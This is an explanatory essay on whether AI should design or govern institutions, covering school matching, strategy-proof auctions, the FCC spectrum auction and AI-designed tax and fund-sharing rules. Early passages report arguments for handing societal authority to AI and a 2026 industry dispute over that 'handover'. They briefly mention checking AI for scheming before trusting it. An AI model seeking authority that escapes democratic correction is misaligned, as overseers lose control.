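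- Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

The first two comparisons leave out that voters can dismiss their representatives and that children grow up and get the vote. Lazar's point that medicine is a special case weakens the cancer comparison, since trials can verify medicine's results and doctors want what patients want. The third reply depends on whether digital minds can be conscious and how many there will be, and nobody knows either. The fourth offers very little to a family that wants a say over schools next year, unless the human part of the bargain includes ordinary democratic government.

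Much of the argument depends on how bad the alternative would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without such guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If so, keeping humans in control would lose more than 99% of the future's possible value, and almost any loss of democracy would seem small by comparison. These figures are openly guesses, and someone who put the loss at 20% would have far less reason to give up control.

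Bentham's Bulldog does not want to hand anything important to today's AI systems. AI should first show strong evidence that it isn't scheming, along with stable preferences, philosophical skill and a willingness to revise its values. It should also do well at lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then advise on high-stakes ones for a period. A cautious school board could set similar conditions before adopting an AI-designed rule.

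### The dispute of November 2026

The argument about handing over control became a public dispute between AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. According to Mills, people who hold this view often argue by analogy to self-driving cars: once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

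Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, though he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy that would be a very large allocation mechanism, with AI systems distributing resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using standards derived from human values.

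Leaders of rival companies took the other side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and had warned the UN Security Council in September about systems making decisions that people no longer understand or control.

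Amodei responded the day the Axios story appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

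Not everyone was convinced by Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), however, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements in *Being Against Handoverism*, and adds that people are obviously already giving some decisions to AI, for instance whenever they let it write software.

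Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He is more open to the second because it could save many lives, though he would slow or stop it in some cases. On this account, which is narrower than Arneson's, results can justify leaving a task to a machine but not giving it political authority.

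### Designing a rule and ruling

Designing an institution can be a task in this sense. A school board could decide that it wants to place more children in schools they like and to keep siblings together, then ask an AI to find the best rule for assigning places. The board could vote to adopt the rule and later vote to repeal it. An AI would be ruling if it chose the goals, put the rule into force and could refuse to withdraw it. A person can consistently accept design by AI and reject rule by AI, and Wang's and Altman's statements are compatible with that.

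The arguments for letting AI govern also don't automatically apply to letting it design institutions. Speed may matter in a crisis that unfolds in minutes, but a school district has months to choose an assignment procedure and a legislature can spend a year on a tax bill. An AI's moral wisdom matters less if elected officials set the objective. The remaining argument is that an AI can find a rule that serves the objective better, and that is much easier to test.

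The two can still be hard to tell apart in practice. An elected council might vote for a tax schedule because an AI forecast that it would raise wages, even though no one on the council could judge the forecast or follow the schedule. The council would formally be in charge, but it would have little basis for its decision except the AI's assurance.

### Results that someone else can measure

Judging an institution by its results requires someone other than the designer to measure them. Monetary policy meets this condition fairly well. The British government tells the Bank of England to aim for 2% inflation, and the Office for National Statistics, a separate body, measures it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to write to the Chancellor of the Exchequer to explain why. Most people couldn't follow the Bank's models, but they can find out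 whether the Bank met its target.

Self-driving cars meet the condition too. Police and insurers can count crashes without understanding the software, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better.

School assignment is a promising case. If families rank schools honestly, an independent evaluator can run the old and new procedures on the same rankings and count how many families do better under each. The evaluator needs the data, and the district needs to define "better" before seeing the results. The comparison doesn't work if either procedure rewards families for misreporting their preferences, as Boston's immediate acceptance procedure did.

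For taxes, the evaluator can't just run the old schedule again. People change how much they work when their taxes change, a recession may arrive in the same year, and the effects on children's lives may take decades to appear. Farrell and Shalizi think nobody can predict how complex technologies will interact with complex societies, but researchers can study the consequences as they happen. That favours trying a new schedule in one place before adopting it everywhere, and counts against relying on a forecast from the system that designed it.

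Independent measurement is even harder when people let AI choose the goals. Bentham's Bulldog proposes checking an AI's philosophical ability with benchmarks and a survey of professional philosophers, which outsiders could carry out. But to find out whether the values an AI has settled on are objectively right, Bentham's Bulldog says people should ask the AI. The economy in Amodei's 2024 essay could have a similar problem. If AI systems decide what deserves a reward as well as who receives one, an outside evaluator can check their results only against a standard that people have set for themselves.

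## The case for simple choices in front of complex computation

A rule can be complicated while the choice it gives each person is simple. On this view, an institution may use computation of any complexity, as long as participants can see what to do and check what happened to them. The imagined neural network for New York's high schools would be acceptable if every family could see that ranking schools honestly was its best strategy and could check its child's result, perhaps against a published cutoff.

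Supporters of this position don't ask people to understand how a rule works, but they wouldn't accept a network just because it placed more children in schools they liked. If parents couldn't tell how to fill in the form, families who could afford advice would do better than the rest.

### When the best choice is obvious

Even in a strategy-proof mechanism, people may not be able to see that honesty is their best choice. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines a stronger property to identify the mechanisms in which they can see this.

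A strategy is a complete plan for what to do at every point where a participant might have to act. Let S be the truthful strategy and T any other. S is obviously dominant if, for every T and at every point where S and T first call for different actions:

best possible result of T ≤ worst possible result of S

The best and worst results cover everything that chance and other participants might do from that point on. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if truthful play is obviously dominant for every participant, whatever their preferences. Ordinary strategy-proofness only requires S to do at least as well as T in each case taken separately.

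When the price in a clock auction reaches $30, the earlier bidder, who values the item at $40, can quit and get nothing, or stay and plan to quit at $40. Staying passes the test because its worst result is losing the auction and paying nothing, which is the same as quitting. If the bidder wins, the price will be at most $40.

A sealed second-price auction fails the same test. Suppose a bidder who values the item at $40 considers bidding $50. The worst result of bidding $40 is to lose and get nothing. The best result of bidding $50 is to win when the highest rival bid is, say, $5, for a gain of $35. That looks like a reason to bid $50, unless the bidder compares the two bids against each possible rival bid and sees that $40 would also have beaten $5.

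| Situation | Worst result of honest play | Best result of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Clock at $30: stay, or quit now | $0 | $0 |
| Clock at $41: quit, or stay | $0 | a loss of $1 |
| Sealed bid: $40, or $50 | $0 | a gain of $35 if the highest rival bid is $5 |

The two auctions give the same result if everyone plays well, yet people in laboratory experiments make far more mistakes with sealed bids.

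The best choice in serial dictatorship is also more obvious in one version than in another. If students come forward in a random order and each picks from the schools that still have places, taking your favourite is plainly best. Li points out that if students instead hand in ranked lists and a computer runs the same procedure, an honest list might get you your third choice, while a list with your second choice on top might get you your second. Honesty is still best, but to see why, you have to reason about where you might fall in the order.

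### What a participant needs to know about the rule

Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a participant could recognise it as best from a partial description of the rules. This description covers the choices the participant might face and the outcomes that could follow each one, but not how those outcomes depend on what other people do.

In an example adapted from Li, you choose left or right while another player makes a choice you can't see. Left can pay you $4 or $2, and right can pay you $3 or $1. In one version of the game, the other player's choice determines whether you are choosing between $4 and $3 or between $2 and $1, so left is always better. In another version, you are choosing between $4 and $1 or between $2 and $3, so left is sometimes worse. If you know only the amounts each choice can pay, you can't tell which version you are playing.

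Truthful play is obviously dominant if it is best in every mechanism that fits the partial description. If it isn't, Li shows how to construct a mechanism that fits the description but makes honesty a mistake. For a sealed second-price auction, a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid, is close to such a mechanism. In both auctions, a bidder either wins and pays no more than their bid, or loses and pays nothing. But in the third-price auction, it can make sense to bid more than the item is worth to you. A bidder who has only the partial description doesn't know which auction they are in.

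This theorem is the strongest argument for allowing complex computation. The designer can make anything the partial description leaves out as complicated as they like, even a neural network with billions of parameters, and participants will still have all they need to choose well. Maruo and colleagues' network, which decides the order in which people choose, could work this way if people then picked in person instead of handing in lists.

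The theorem also shows that if a mechanism is strategy-proof but not obviously so, participants have to know more of the rule or take somebody's word that honesty is best. A school district could give parents the menu description that Gonczarowski and colleagues propose, but parents would have to trust the district that their own list couldn't change the menu.

Such assurances are sometimes wrong. Li recounts that the program matching American medical graduates to their first jobs used to tell applicants, falsely, that ranking their choices honestly was the best strategy under its algorithm. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions. Li thinks both were genuine mistakes. Developers of an AI-designed mechanism could easily make another, especially if they had only estimated how much people could gain by misreporting.

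Suppose an operator can make only promises that the recipient could tell were broken, such as "your price will never go back down" or "you may quit whenever you like". Li proved in a second theorem that the rules this operator can carry out are exactly those that some obviously strategy-proof mechanism can carry out. A bidder in a clock auction would notice if the auctioneer refused to let them quit, but might not notice an invented rival bid.

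### Looking ahead

Obvious strategy-proofness can count a chess strategy as obviously dominant even though strong players often fail to find it. If White can force a win from some position, the worst result of the winning strategy is a win, and no other strategy can do better. The definition assumes that people can plan all of their own future moves, but not that they can predict anyone else's.

Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, limit how far ahead participants have to plan. In a one-step simple mechanism, participants only need to plan their current move and their next one. They treat everything after that as unknown, including their own later moves. The worst result of the current move must still be at least as good as the best result of any alternative.

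A clock auction meets this standard. When the price is $1, a bidder who values the item at $40 can reason that staying in now and quitting at $2 might win the item cheaply and can't lose money. At $2, the bidder drops the plan to quit and reasons the same way about $3. The plans are inconsistent with one another, but following each in turn keeps the bidder in until the price reaches $40. Chess fails the standard because winning usually requires planning many moves ahead.

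Pycia and Troyan's strictest standard allows no planning. A shop's fixed price meets it, as does choosing once from a menu. A clock auction usually doesn't, because a bidder who couldn't count on quitting later might end up paying too much. In general, a stricter standard leaves a designer fewer rules to choose from. But Pycia and Troyan prove that in settings such as single-item auctions, one-step simple mechanisms, which meet a more realistic standard, can achieve any allocation that obviously strategy-proof ones can.

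Some hard problems meet even the strictest of these standards. Sudoku is one, as Zhang (2026) observes in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*. The solver has no opponents and makes only one decision, how to fill in the grid, so no result could be better than the correct solution. The puzzle is hard because the solver has to search through so many possible grids.

The definitions also exclude some easy games. In one of Zhang's examples, two players each pick a whole number from 0 up to a limit, and each receives their own number plus a large multiple of the other's. If the limit is 10 and the multiple is 20, picking 10 is always best, since each step up earns one more point whatever the other player does. But the game isn't obviously strategy-proof, because picking 10 earns only 10 points if the other player picks 0, whereas picking 9 earns 209 if the other player picks 10.

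Zhang suggests that people can often find the best choice by comparing similar options. In a sealed second-price auction with whole-dollar bids, raising a bid by one dollar changes the result in only one case. Clock auctions may help partly because they prompt bidders to make this comparison when they decide, at each price, whether to stop or go one step further. If Zhang is right, a clearer presentation could make some other strategy-proof mechanisms easy to use as well. A legal requirement of obvious strategy-proofness would then exclude some rules that people can handle, and it would still need to exclude puzzles.

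### The US incentive auction

The largest test of this approach so far took place in 2016 and 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used auctions to move part of the broadcast spectrum from television to mobile internet. Congress had authorised the process in 2012. The FCC bought licences from television stations in a "reverse" auction, moved the remaining stations onto fewer channels, and sold the cleared frequencies to wireless companies in a "forward" auction.

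People designed the rules, but the auction resembles what an AI-designed institution might look like to its participants. Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, explain the reverse auction, which they helped design as advisers to the FCC. It worked as follows:

1. The FCC made each station an opening offer for its licence.
2. In each round, the FCC lowered some of the offers. A station whose offer fell could accept the lower price and continue, or quit and stay on the air.
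3. Before lowering an offer, the FCC used software to check that it could still find a channel for that station alongside all the stations that had already quit.
4. If the software couldn't find one, the FCC froze the offer, and the station sold its licence at that price.

The check in step 3 is a graph-colouring problem. Each station is a dot, and a line joins any two stations that would interfere. The software had to give every dot a colour, representing a channel, so that no line joined two dots of the same colour. Li counts up to 3,000 dots, joined by the 2.7 million interference constraints. As far as anyone knew when the FCC designed the auction, the worst-case computing time for such problems grows exponentially with the number of stations.

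The FCC had to run about 75,000 of these checks. Engineers used machine learning to build software that, in simulations, solved more than 99% of them within two seconds. When the software ran out of time, the FCC treated the station as impossible to place and froze its offer. This could make the auction more expensive for the government, but a station still couldn't do better by bidding dishonestly.

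The offers themselves came from a formula. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, report that the FCC multiplied a falling base price, which started at $900, by a number called the station's broadcast volume:

broadcast volume = 17.253 × √(population served × number of interference constraints)

The largest broadcast volume was 1,000,000, so the highest opening offer was $900 million. The FCC published every station's broadcast volume beforehand. A station that reached four times as many people as another, with the same number of constraints, received offers twice as high.

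The owner of a single station could ignore nearly all of this and quit once the offer fell below the station's value to them. Milgrom and Segal say that truthful bidding is best even for a bidder who does not understand the rule for lowering prices, or does not trust the auctioneer to follow it. The bidder only needs to know that the offer will never rise and that they can quit whenever it falls.

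Milgrom and Segal wanted the auction to attract hundreds of small broadcasters, most of whom would not hire expensive consultants. They admit that the rules for choosing winners were "barely comprehensible and certainly not computable" for these owners. About 54% of independently owned stations took part, compared with 40% of chain-owned stations. That fits their hope that simple choices would draw in small owners, although chains may have had other reasons to stay away.

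The obvious alternative was a Vickrey auction, which extends the second-price auction to many items and picks the most efficient set of sellers. But it calculates each payment from the difference between two enormous totals, so with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in either total would change a payment by 20 times the value of an average station. In simulations with 202 stations around New York, the Vickrey auction took more than 90 days of computing time on average, while the FCC's design, which gave sellers simple choices, took an hour and a half. The stations that went off the air were worth 5% more in total, on average, under the FCC's design than under the efficient choice, but the government paid 24% less.

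The FCC began by trying to clear 126 megahertz of spectrum, and reduced its target each time the stations wanted more than the wireless companies would pay:

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations' price | Wireless companies' offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

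In the end, 145 stations went off the air and another 30 moved to less valuable frequencies. The US Treasury received more than $7 billion. Doraszelski and colleagues call the auction "a triumph of modern market design", but they also found a way for some bidders to exploit it.

### Owners of several stations

The proof that honesty is best assumes each bidder has one station to sell, but many owners had more. After the FCC announced its plans, private equity firms bought stations, often several in the same city, though these firms accounted for only a small part of all joint ownership.

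Doraszelski and colleagues use a small example to show how such an owner could gain. Suppose there are three stations and only one channel left, so the FCC has to buy out two. One firm owns station A, worth $100 million, and station C, worth $300 million. A rival owns station B, worth $500 million. The FCC starts by offering $900 million for each station.

If everyone bids honestly, B quits when the offer falls to $500 million and takes the only channel. The firm sells A and C for $500 million each, for a profit of $600 million. If the firm instead withdraws C at the start, C takes the channel and the FCC has to buy A and B for $900 million each. The firm then makes a profit of $800 million on A alone and still owns C. The government pays $1.8 billion for two stations instead of $1 billion.

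Obvious strategy-proofness does rule out some kinds of collusion. The members of a group of bidders can't all gain by departing from honest play, because the first to depart can't gain. In the example, though, station C gives up a profit of $200 million so that A can earn an extra $400 million. A single owner of both stations comes out $200 million ahead, but if the stations had separate owners, A's would have to secretly compensate C's owner for the loss.

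Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the value of each eligible station and simulated the auction with and without strategic withholding. At the initial target of 126 megahertz, withholding raised total payments by 42.4%, from $15.8 billion to $22.5 billion. At the final target of 84 megahertz, it raised them by 13.5%, from $2.48 billion to $2.81 billion. Withholding only about 29 stations produced the smaller increase. Much of the money went to owners of single stations, whose payments rose by 12.9% even though they bid honestly.

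Withholding hardly changed the total value of the stations that sold, so most of the cost was a transfer from taxpayers to station owners. Doraszelski and colleagues doubt that the government would have cleared more spectrum without withholding, since the stations' price in stage 3 was more than double what wireless companies offered.

The simulations fell well short of the $10.1 billion that the FCC paid. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to assuming that every eligible station took part and that owners never withheld a station in one city to raise prices in another. When they included only the stations that took part, predicted payments rose to $4.76 billion and the effect of withholding fell to 9.8%. The estimates are therefore better evidence that withholding could be profitable than of how much it cost taxpayers. The private equity firms' behavior is also consistent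 with withholding. They sold 40% of their stations in the auction, usually at a large profit, and soon resold another 54% outside it at a loss.

Milgrom and Segal had noted the weakness, saying that market power became a bigger concern after the design was largely complete, as investors bought up stations, and that their priority had been to attract small owners. Doraszelski and colleagues tested a fairly simple change, requiring an owner who withheld a station to also withhold any others it owned with a higher broadcast volume. In their tests, this removed between 71% and 89% of the increase, although they did not consider whether the FCC could legally have imposed it.

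Similar gaps can appear wherever participants care about more than one result. A family with two children may want them at the same school, and a guarantee that honesty is best for each child separately doesn't cover that preference. The program for medical graduates lets couples apply together, which breaks its guarantee in theory, but Li cites computer experiments in which an applicant's chance of being able to gain by misreporting was only about 1 in 10,000. A designer who promises simple choices should therefore say whom the promise covers and measure how much everyone else could gain by misreporting.

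### What a simple choice leaves unexplained

You can know your best move without knowing whether you were treated fairly. Suppose the FCC froze one station's offer at $30 million, while the offer for a similar station across town fell to $12 million before its owner sold. Even if both owners bid correctly, the second might want to know whether the software really found room for the station at every lower price, and would have had no practical way to check.

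Honest bidding is an owner's best strategy even if the auctioneer ignores the price rule, so the guarantee that makes the auction easy to enter doesn't help owners tell whether the auctioneer followed the rule. An official could favour a friend by lowering everyone else's offers faster, and honest bidding would still be the other owners' best strategy. To check how they were treated, participants need something more than a simple choice, such as records that an independent expert can test.

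Participants can know a good strategy and still not know whether the institution has the right aim. The FCC's formula gave weight to the population a station served and to how hard it was to place on another channel. An owner might have thought a public or religious broadcaster deserved different treatment. Viewers also had an interest, since some lost channels, but they weren't participants and had no choice to make.

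A station owner who distrusted the process could turn down every offer and stay on the air, though perhaps on a different channel. But people can't decline to pay tax, and few families can easily leave a school system. A simple choice protects them less, because even their best option may be bad.

Suppose a tax authority used a neural network to set each household's tax, and sent each a page showing how much it would keep of every extra $100 it earned. The page would be a menu, which meets even Pycia and Troyan's strictest standard. A parent could read it and decide whether a second job was worth taking, as Fuller and Vredenburgh would want. But if the page showed $55 and a neighbour's showed $70, the parent couldn't tell whether the difference was a mistake, or argue that it was unjust, without learning which facts the network had used and who had decided they should count.

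## How much AI-designed mechanisms have improved on human designs

The argument for accepting rules that people can't understand depends on how much better those rules work than human designs. Researchers have tried to measure the improvement for taxes, shared funds, auctions and decisions about where to put public facilities. They usually choose a score, such as a seller's revenue, have an AI search for rules that raise it, and compare the best ones with a good human design.

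Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm began this line of work in 2002 by treating the choice of a mechanism as an optimisation problem. A computer listed every combination of values that participants might have, then worked out the best outcome for each while ensuring that nobody could gain by lying. The list soon became unmanageable, since three bidders, two items and ten possible values for each item already produce a million entries. In the late 2010s, researchers began replacing the list with neural networks, which can calculate an outcome for any set of bids.

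### Taxes

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues compared AI-designed taxes with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula gives the best marginal tax rate, meaning the share of the next dollar that the government takes, at each level of income:

tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value that society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The number a is higher when many people earn about that income and few earn more. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. If G is 0.4, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is about 55%. If e is 1 instead, the best rate falls to 23%.

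The formula leaves out the effect that one person's response to tax has on others. For example, a builder who works less also buys less wood, so wood sellers earn less. Zheng and colleagues created a small simulated economy that includes such effects. Four or ten AI agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. A house earns 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the government sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and it later divides the revenue equally.

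The agents learn by trial and error how to end up better off after tax. An AI planner learns in the same way to set tax rates that raise a measure of social welfare. Training both at once is unstable, because agents that face high taxes before they have learned to earn much may stop working, and the planner then bases its rates on that mistaken behaviour. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agents practise without taxes, then under random taxes, before the planner started learning.

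In a simple economy that satisfied Saez's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same rates as the formula. In the economy with trading, it did better:

| Measure of welfare | Gain over Saez, 4 agents | Gain over Saez, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' wellbeing, with more weight on the poor | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez formula an advantage in the comparison by trying many values for the elasticity and using the one that made the formula perform best. That value was about 3, whereas a standard statistical estimate for the four-agent economy was 0.87. The gains were smaller with ten agents, which suggests they might be smaller still in a country of millions, although two population sizes are too few to establish a trend.

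In the four-agent economy, the planner's schedule differed from an ordinary income tax by setting its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just above and below. Richer agents learned to exploit schedules like this by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% on the next 120 and 10% on anything more. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 140 in total, but one that earns 300 in one year and nothing in the other pays only 90. The agents didn't do this under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. Even after these losses, the AI's taxes raised the most revenue.

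Simulated taxpayers could shift their income between years but not hide it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI's lead depends on how welfare is measured and on people responding only in ways the simulation allows. Real taxpayers can also emigrate, retire early or hire an accountant to reduce their taxes.

Each year's schedule has only seven rates, so a taxpayer could work out what they owed. But Zheng and colleagues say the simulated economies are too complex to explain intuitively why those rates are best. Repeated training in one economy produced similar schedules, but small changes to the economy could reverse them. The planner taxed high incomes less than low ones when the two most skilled agents lived where both wood and stone were available, and more when they lived elsewhere. A legislator voting on such a schedule would have to trust that the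 simulation resembled the country in whatever ways mattered.

The gain over Saez also shrank when people replaced the simulated taxpayers. In the simulations in a 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, the AI's taxes beat Saez's by 16% on a measure of the trade-off between equality and productivity. When people recruited online played the game for money, the two scored about the same on that measure, although the AI's taxes did better on a second measure, which favours the poor. Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal".

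Later researchers replaced the planner with a language model. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 100 workers by having a language model act out short biographies, with skills that matched US income data. Another copy of the model proposed changes to the seven US tax brackets and was shown how welfare responded. Its schedule raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, less than the 114% achieved by a version of Saez's approach that Karten and colleagues tuned by trial and error. They nonetheless write in their summary that the planner improved on Saez's solution.

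Gains of that size over the US schedule are less impressive than they sound, because Congress did not write the tax code to maximise the score used in the simulation. That score weighted each worker's wellbeing by the inverse of their income, and the simulation returned all tax revenue to workers in equal payments. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner that made a simulated economy more equal without much loss of productivity. These systems have made AI tax design easier to set up, but their results don't show that it beats a well-tuned formula.

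### Sharing a common fund

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, scored mechanisms by people's votes. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player gets 10 coins a round, and the other three get equal amounts, which are 10 in some games and less in others.

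Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and the three poorer players each contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar principles divide it very differently:

| Rule | Basis for payment | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
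| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Koster and colleagues' first experiment, with 756 people, found problems with all three rules. Under equal shares, contributions fell over time because players could benefit from the fund without paying into it. The libertarian rule encouraged contributions but preserved the initial inequality between players. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players learned to give more but the richer player didn't, perhaps because the richer player could get back less than they put in.

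Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how these people played and voted. Another network then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from the imitators. The researchers tried that rule on new people, added the new data to the old and repeated the process. In the main experiment, with 2,508 people, each group played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final game for extra money. Two further experiments used other rival rules.

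| Rival to the AI's rule | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule that AI designed for perfectly rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The liberal egalitarian rule had come out strongest in a simulated tournament that Koster and colleagues ran among rules mixing the three principles. Against this rule, the AI's rule got 47.4% of the vote in the games with the most unequal starting positions, a statistical tie.

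The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote they won. Beating them is an achievement, but a tax authority could call on people with far more experience.

The contest with the rule for rational players shows that simulations can mislead designers. When endowments were unequal, that rule gave most of the fund to the poorer players, who had three of the four votes. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer players ended up worse off. The planner in *The AI Economist* also learned from agents that sought only their own advantage, so its taxes could fail in a similar way.

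Koster and colleagues gave their network no memory of earlier rounds, which made its behaviour simple enough to draw on a chart. The network pays people roughly according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, but pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. If a formula based on this description won as many votes as the network, a government could adopt the formula and treat the network as a research tool.

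In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Koster and colleagues later removed the need for human-designed rivals during training. Their AI competed for votes against copies of itself, and each new group of voters supplied data for the next version. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven rounds it produced a rule that people preferred to strong human designs. Balaguer and colleagues describe the rule as interpretable and intuitive.

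### Auctions that neural networks run

The economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 how a seller can earn the most, on average, from a single item. Myerson's auction turns each bid v into a score:

score = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

F(v) is the chance that a bidder values the item at less than v, and f(v) measures how common values near v are. If all values between $0 and $100 are equally likely, the score is 2v − 100. The bidder with the highest score wins, unless every score is negative, and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. With bids of $80 and $30, the first bidder wins and pays $50. For some patterns of values, raising a bid can lower its score, so Myerson added a step called ironing, which smooths the scores so that a higher bid never gets a lower score.

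Auctions of several items are much harder to design. Tacchetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that economists had only partly solved even the case of two bidders and two items. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses one neural network to decide who gets what and another to decide what they pay. Training rewards the networks for revenue and penalises them for regret, the amount that bidders could gain by lying. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, RegretNet reproduced the best auctions in cases that economists had solved and earned more than existing designs in cases they hadn't.

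The penalty makes RegretNet only approximately strategy-proof. Researchers estimate regret by having a computer search for profitable lies. The search can miss the most profitable one, so the measured regret can be lower than the true regret but never higher, as Kong and colleagues show. Nobody can determine the true regret by reading the network's parameters. A seller who told bidders that honesty was their best strategy would be relying on the computer's failure to find a profitable lie.

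GemNet, which followed in 2024, restores the guarantee by using menus. For each bidder, a network draws up a list of items and prices using only the other bidders' bids. The bidder then gets the option that is best according to their own bid. Lying can't help because a bidder's own bid has no effect on their menu. Gonczarowski and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain school matching to parents. Two bidders could still choose the same item, so GemNet adjusts the prices after training to prevent this.

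A bidder could follow this argument for bidding honestly without understanding the network, but couldn't find out why an item cost them $40 instead of $30.

Kong and colleagues' audit is the most detailed attempt to explain a neural auction after the fact. They scaled the network's 512 features, and 165 moved an outcome such as revenue steadily in the predicted direction. They also had a language model describe when each feature was active. When another copy of the model used these descriptions to predict that a feature would be active in a new auction, it was right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

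In a version with one item for sale, one of the network's features was almost inactive whenever Myerson's auction would have left the item unsold. The network had apparently learned something like a minimum price without anyone programming it to. An engineer could use findings like these to diagnose a faulty auction, but they don't give bidders a rule they could read.

### Rules written as code

Liu and colleagues had a language model write short programs, which avoid this opacity. Their repair step keeps the auctions strategy-proof even if the model writes a bad program.

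Suppose the model's program gives an item to Ruth if she bids between $50 and $60 or more than $80, but not if she bids between $60 and $80. If Ruth valued the item at $70, she could gain by bidding $55. The repair works as follows:

1. The program names Ruth as the winner at her actual bid.
2. The repair code imagines Ruth bidding the maximum, $100, and lowers this imaginary bid in tiny steps while everyone else's bid stays the same.
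3. It stops when the program would no longer give Ruth the item, which happens at $80.
4. If Ruth bid more than $80, she gets the item for $80. Otherwise nobody gets it and nobody pays.

Ruth now faces a price that her own bid can't change, so she has no reason to lie. The seller sometimes loses a sale, which lowers the program's revenue score and steers the search towards programs that need less repair.

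Liu and colleagues tested this on an auction with two bidders whose values tend to rise and fall together. They also tested a similar method on a problem in which the payments have no natural recipient, as when four neighbours bid for two parking spaces they own jointly. Charging the winners keeps the neighbours bidding honestly, but they want to get back as much of the money as possible without giving anyone a reason to lie. The human-designed rule in this test pays each neighbour half of the lowest bid among the other three.

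| Method | Can a person read the rule? | Average auction revenue | Average amount returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human design | Yes | 0.3857 | 0.4935 |
| Language model's program | Yes | 0.3857 | 0.5838 |
| Language model's program imitating RegretNet | Yes | 0.3857 | 0.5917 |
| RegretNet | No | 0.3878 | 0.6254 |

In the auction, the readable programs only matched the human design, Myerson's auction with ironing. RegretNet earned about 0.5% more, but it did not guarantee honest bidding, so its revenue could fall if bidders learned to exploit it.

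AI design made more difference in the parking-space example. The neighbours' values range from 0 to 1, so their payments average 0.8. The human rule returns about 62% of the payments, the language model's program 73% and RegretNet 78%. The language model's program, which is readable, therefore achieved about two-thirds of RegretNet's improvement over the human rule. Another readable program, which imitated RegretNet, achieved about three-quarters.

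The programs can be harder to understand than they look. One seems to describe an ordinary auction with a minimum price of 0.5, but it earned more than that auction because the repair step changed its prices. Someone who read only the model's few lines of code, and not the repair code, would misunderstand the rule.

The language models also drew on earlier human work. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed about 200 attempts to rediscover Myerson's formula by trial and error, while stronger models produced it in one or two and could explain where it came from. Liu and colleagues point out that remembering a known answer doesn't help with an unsolved problem.

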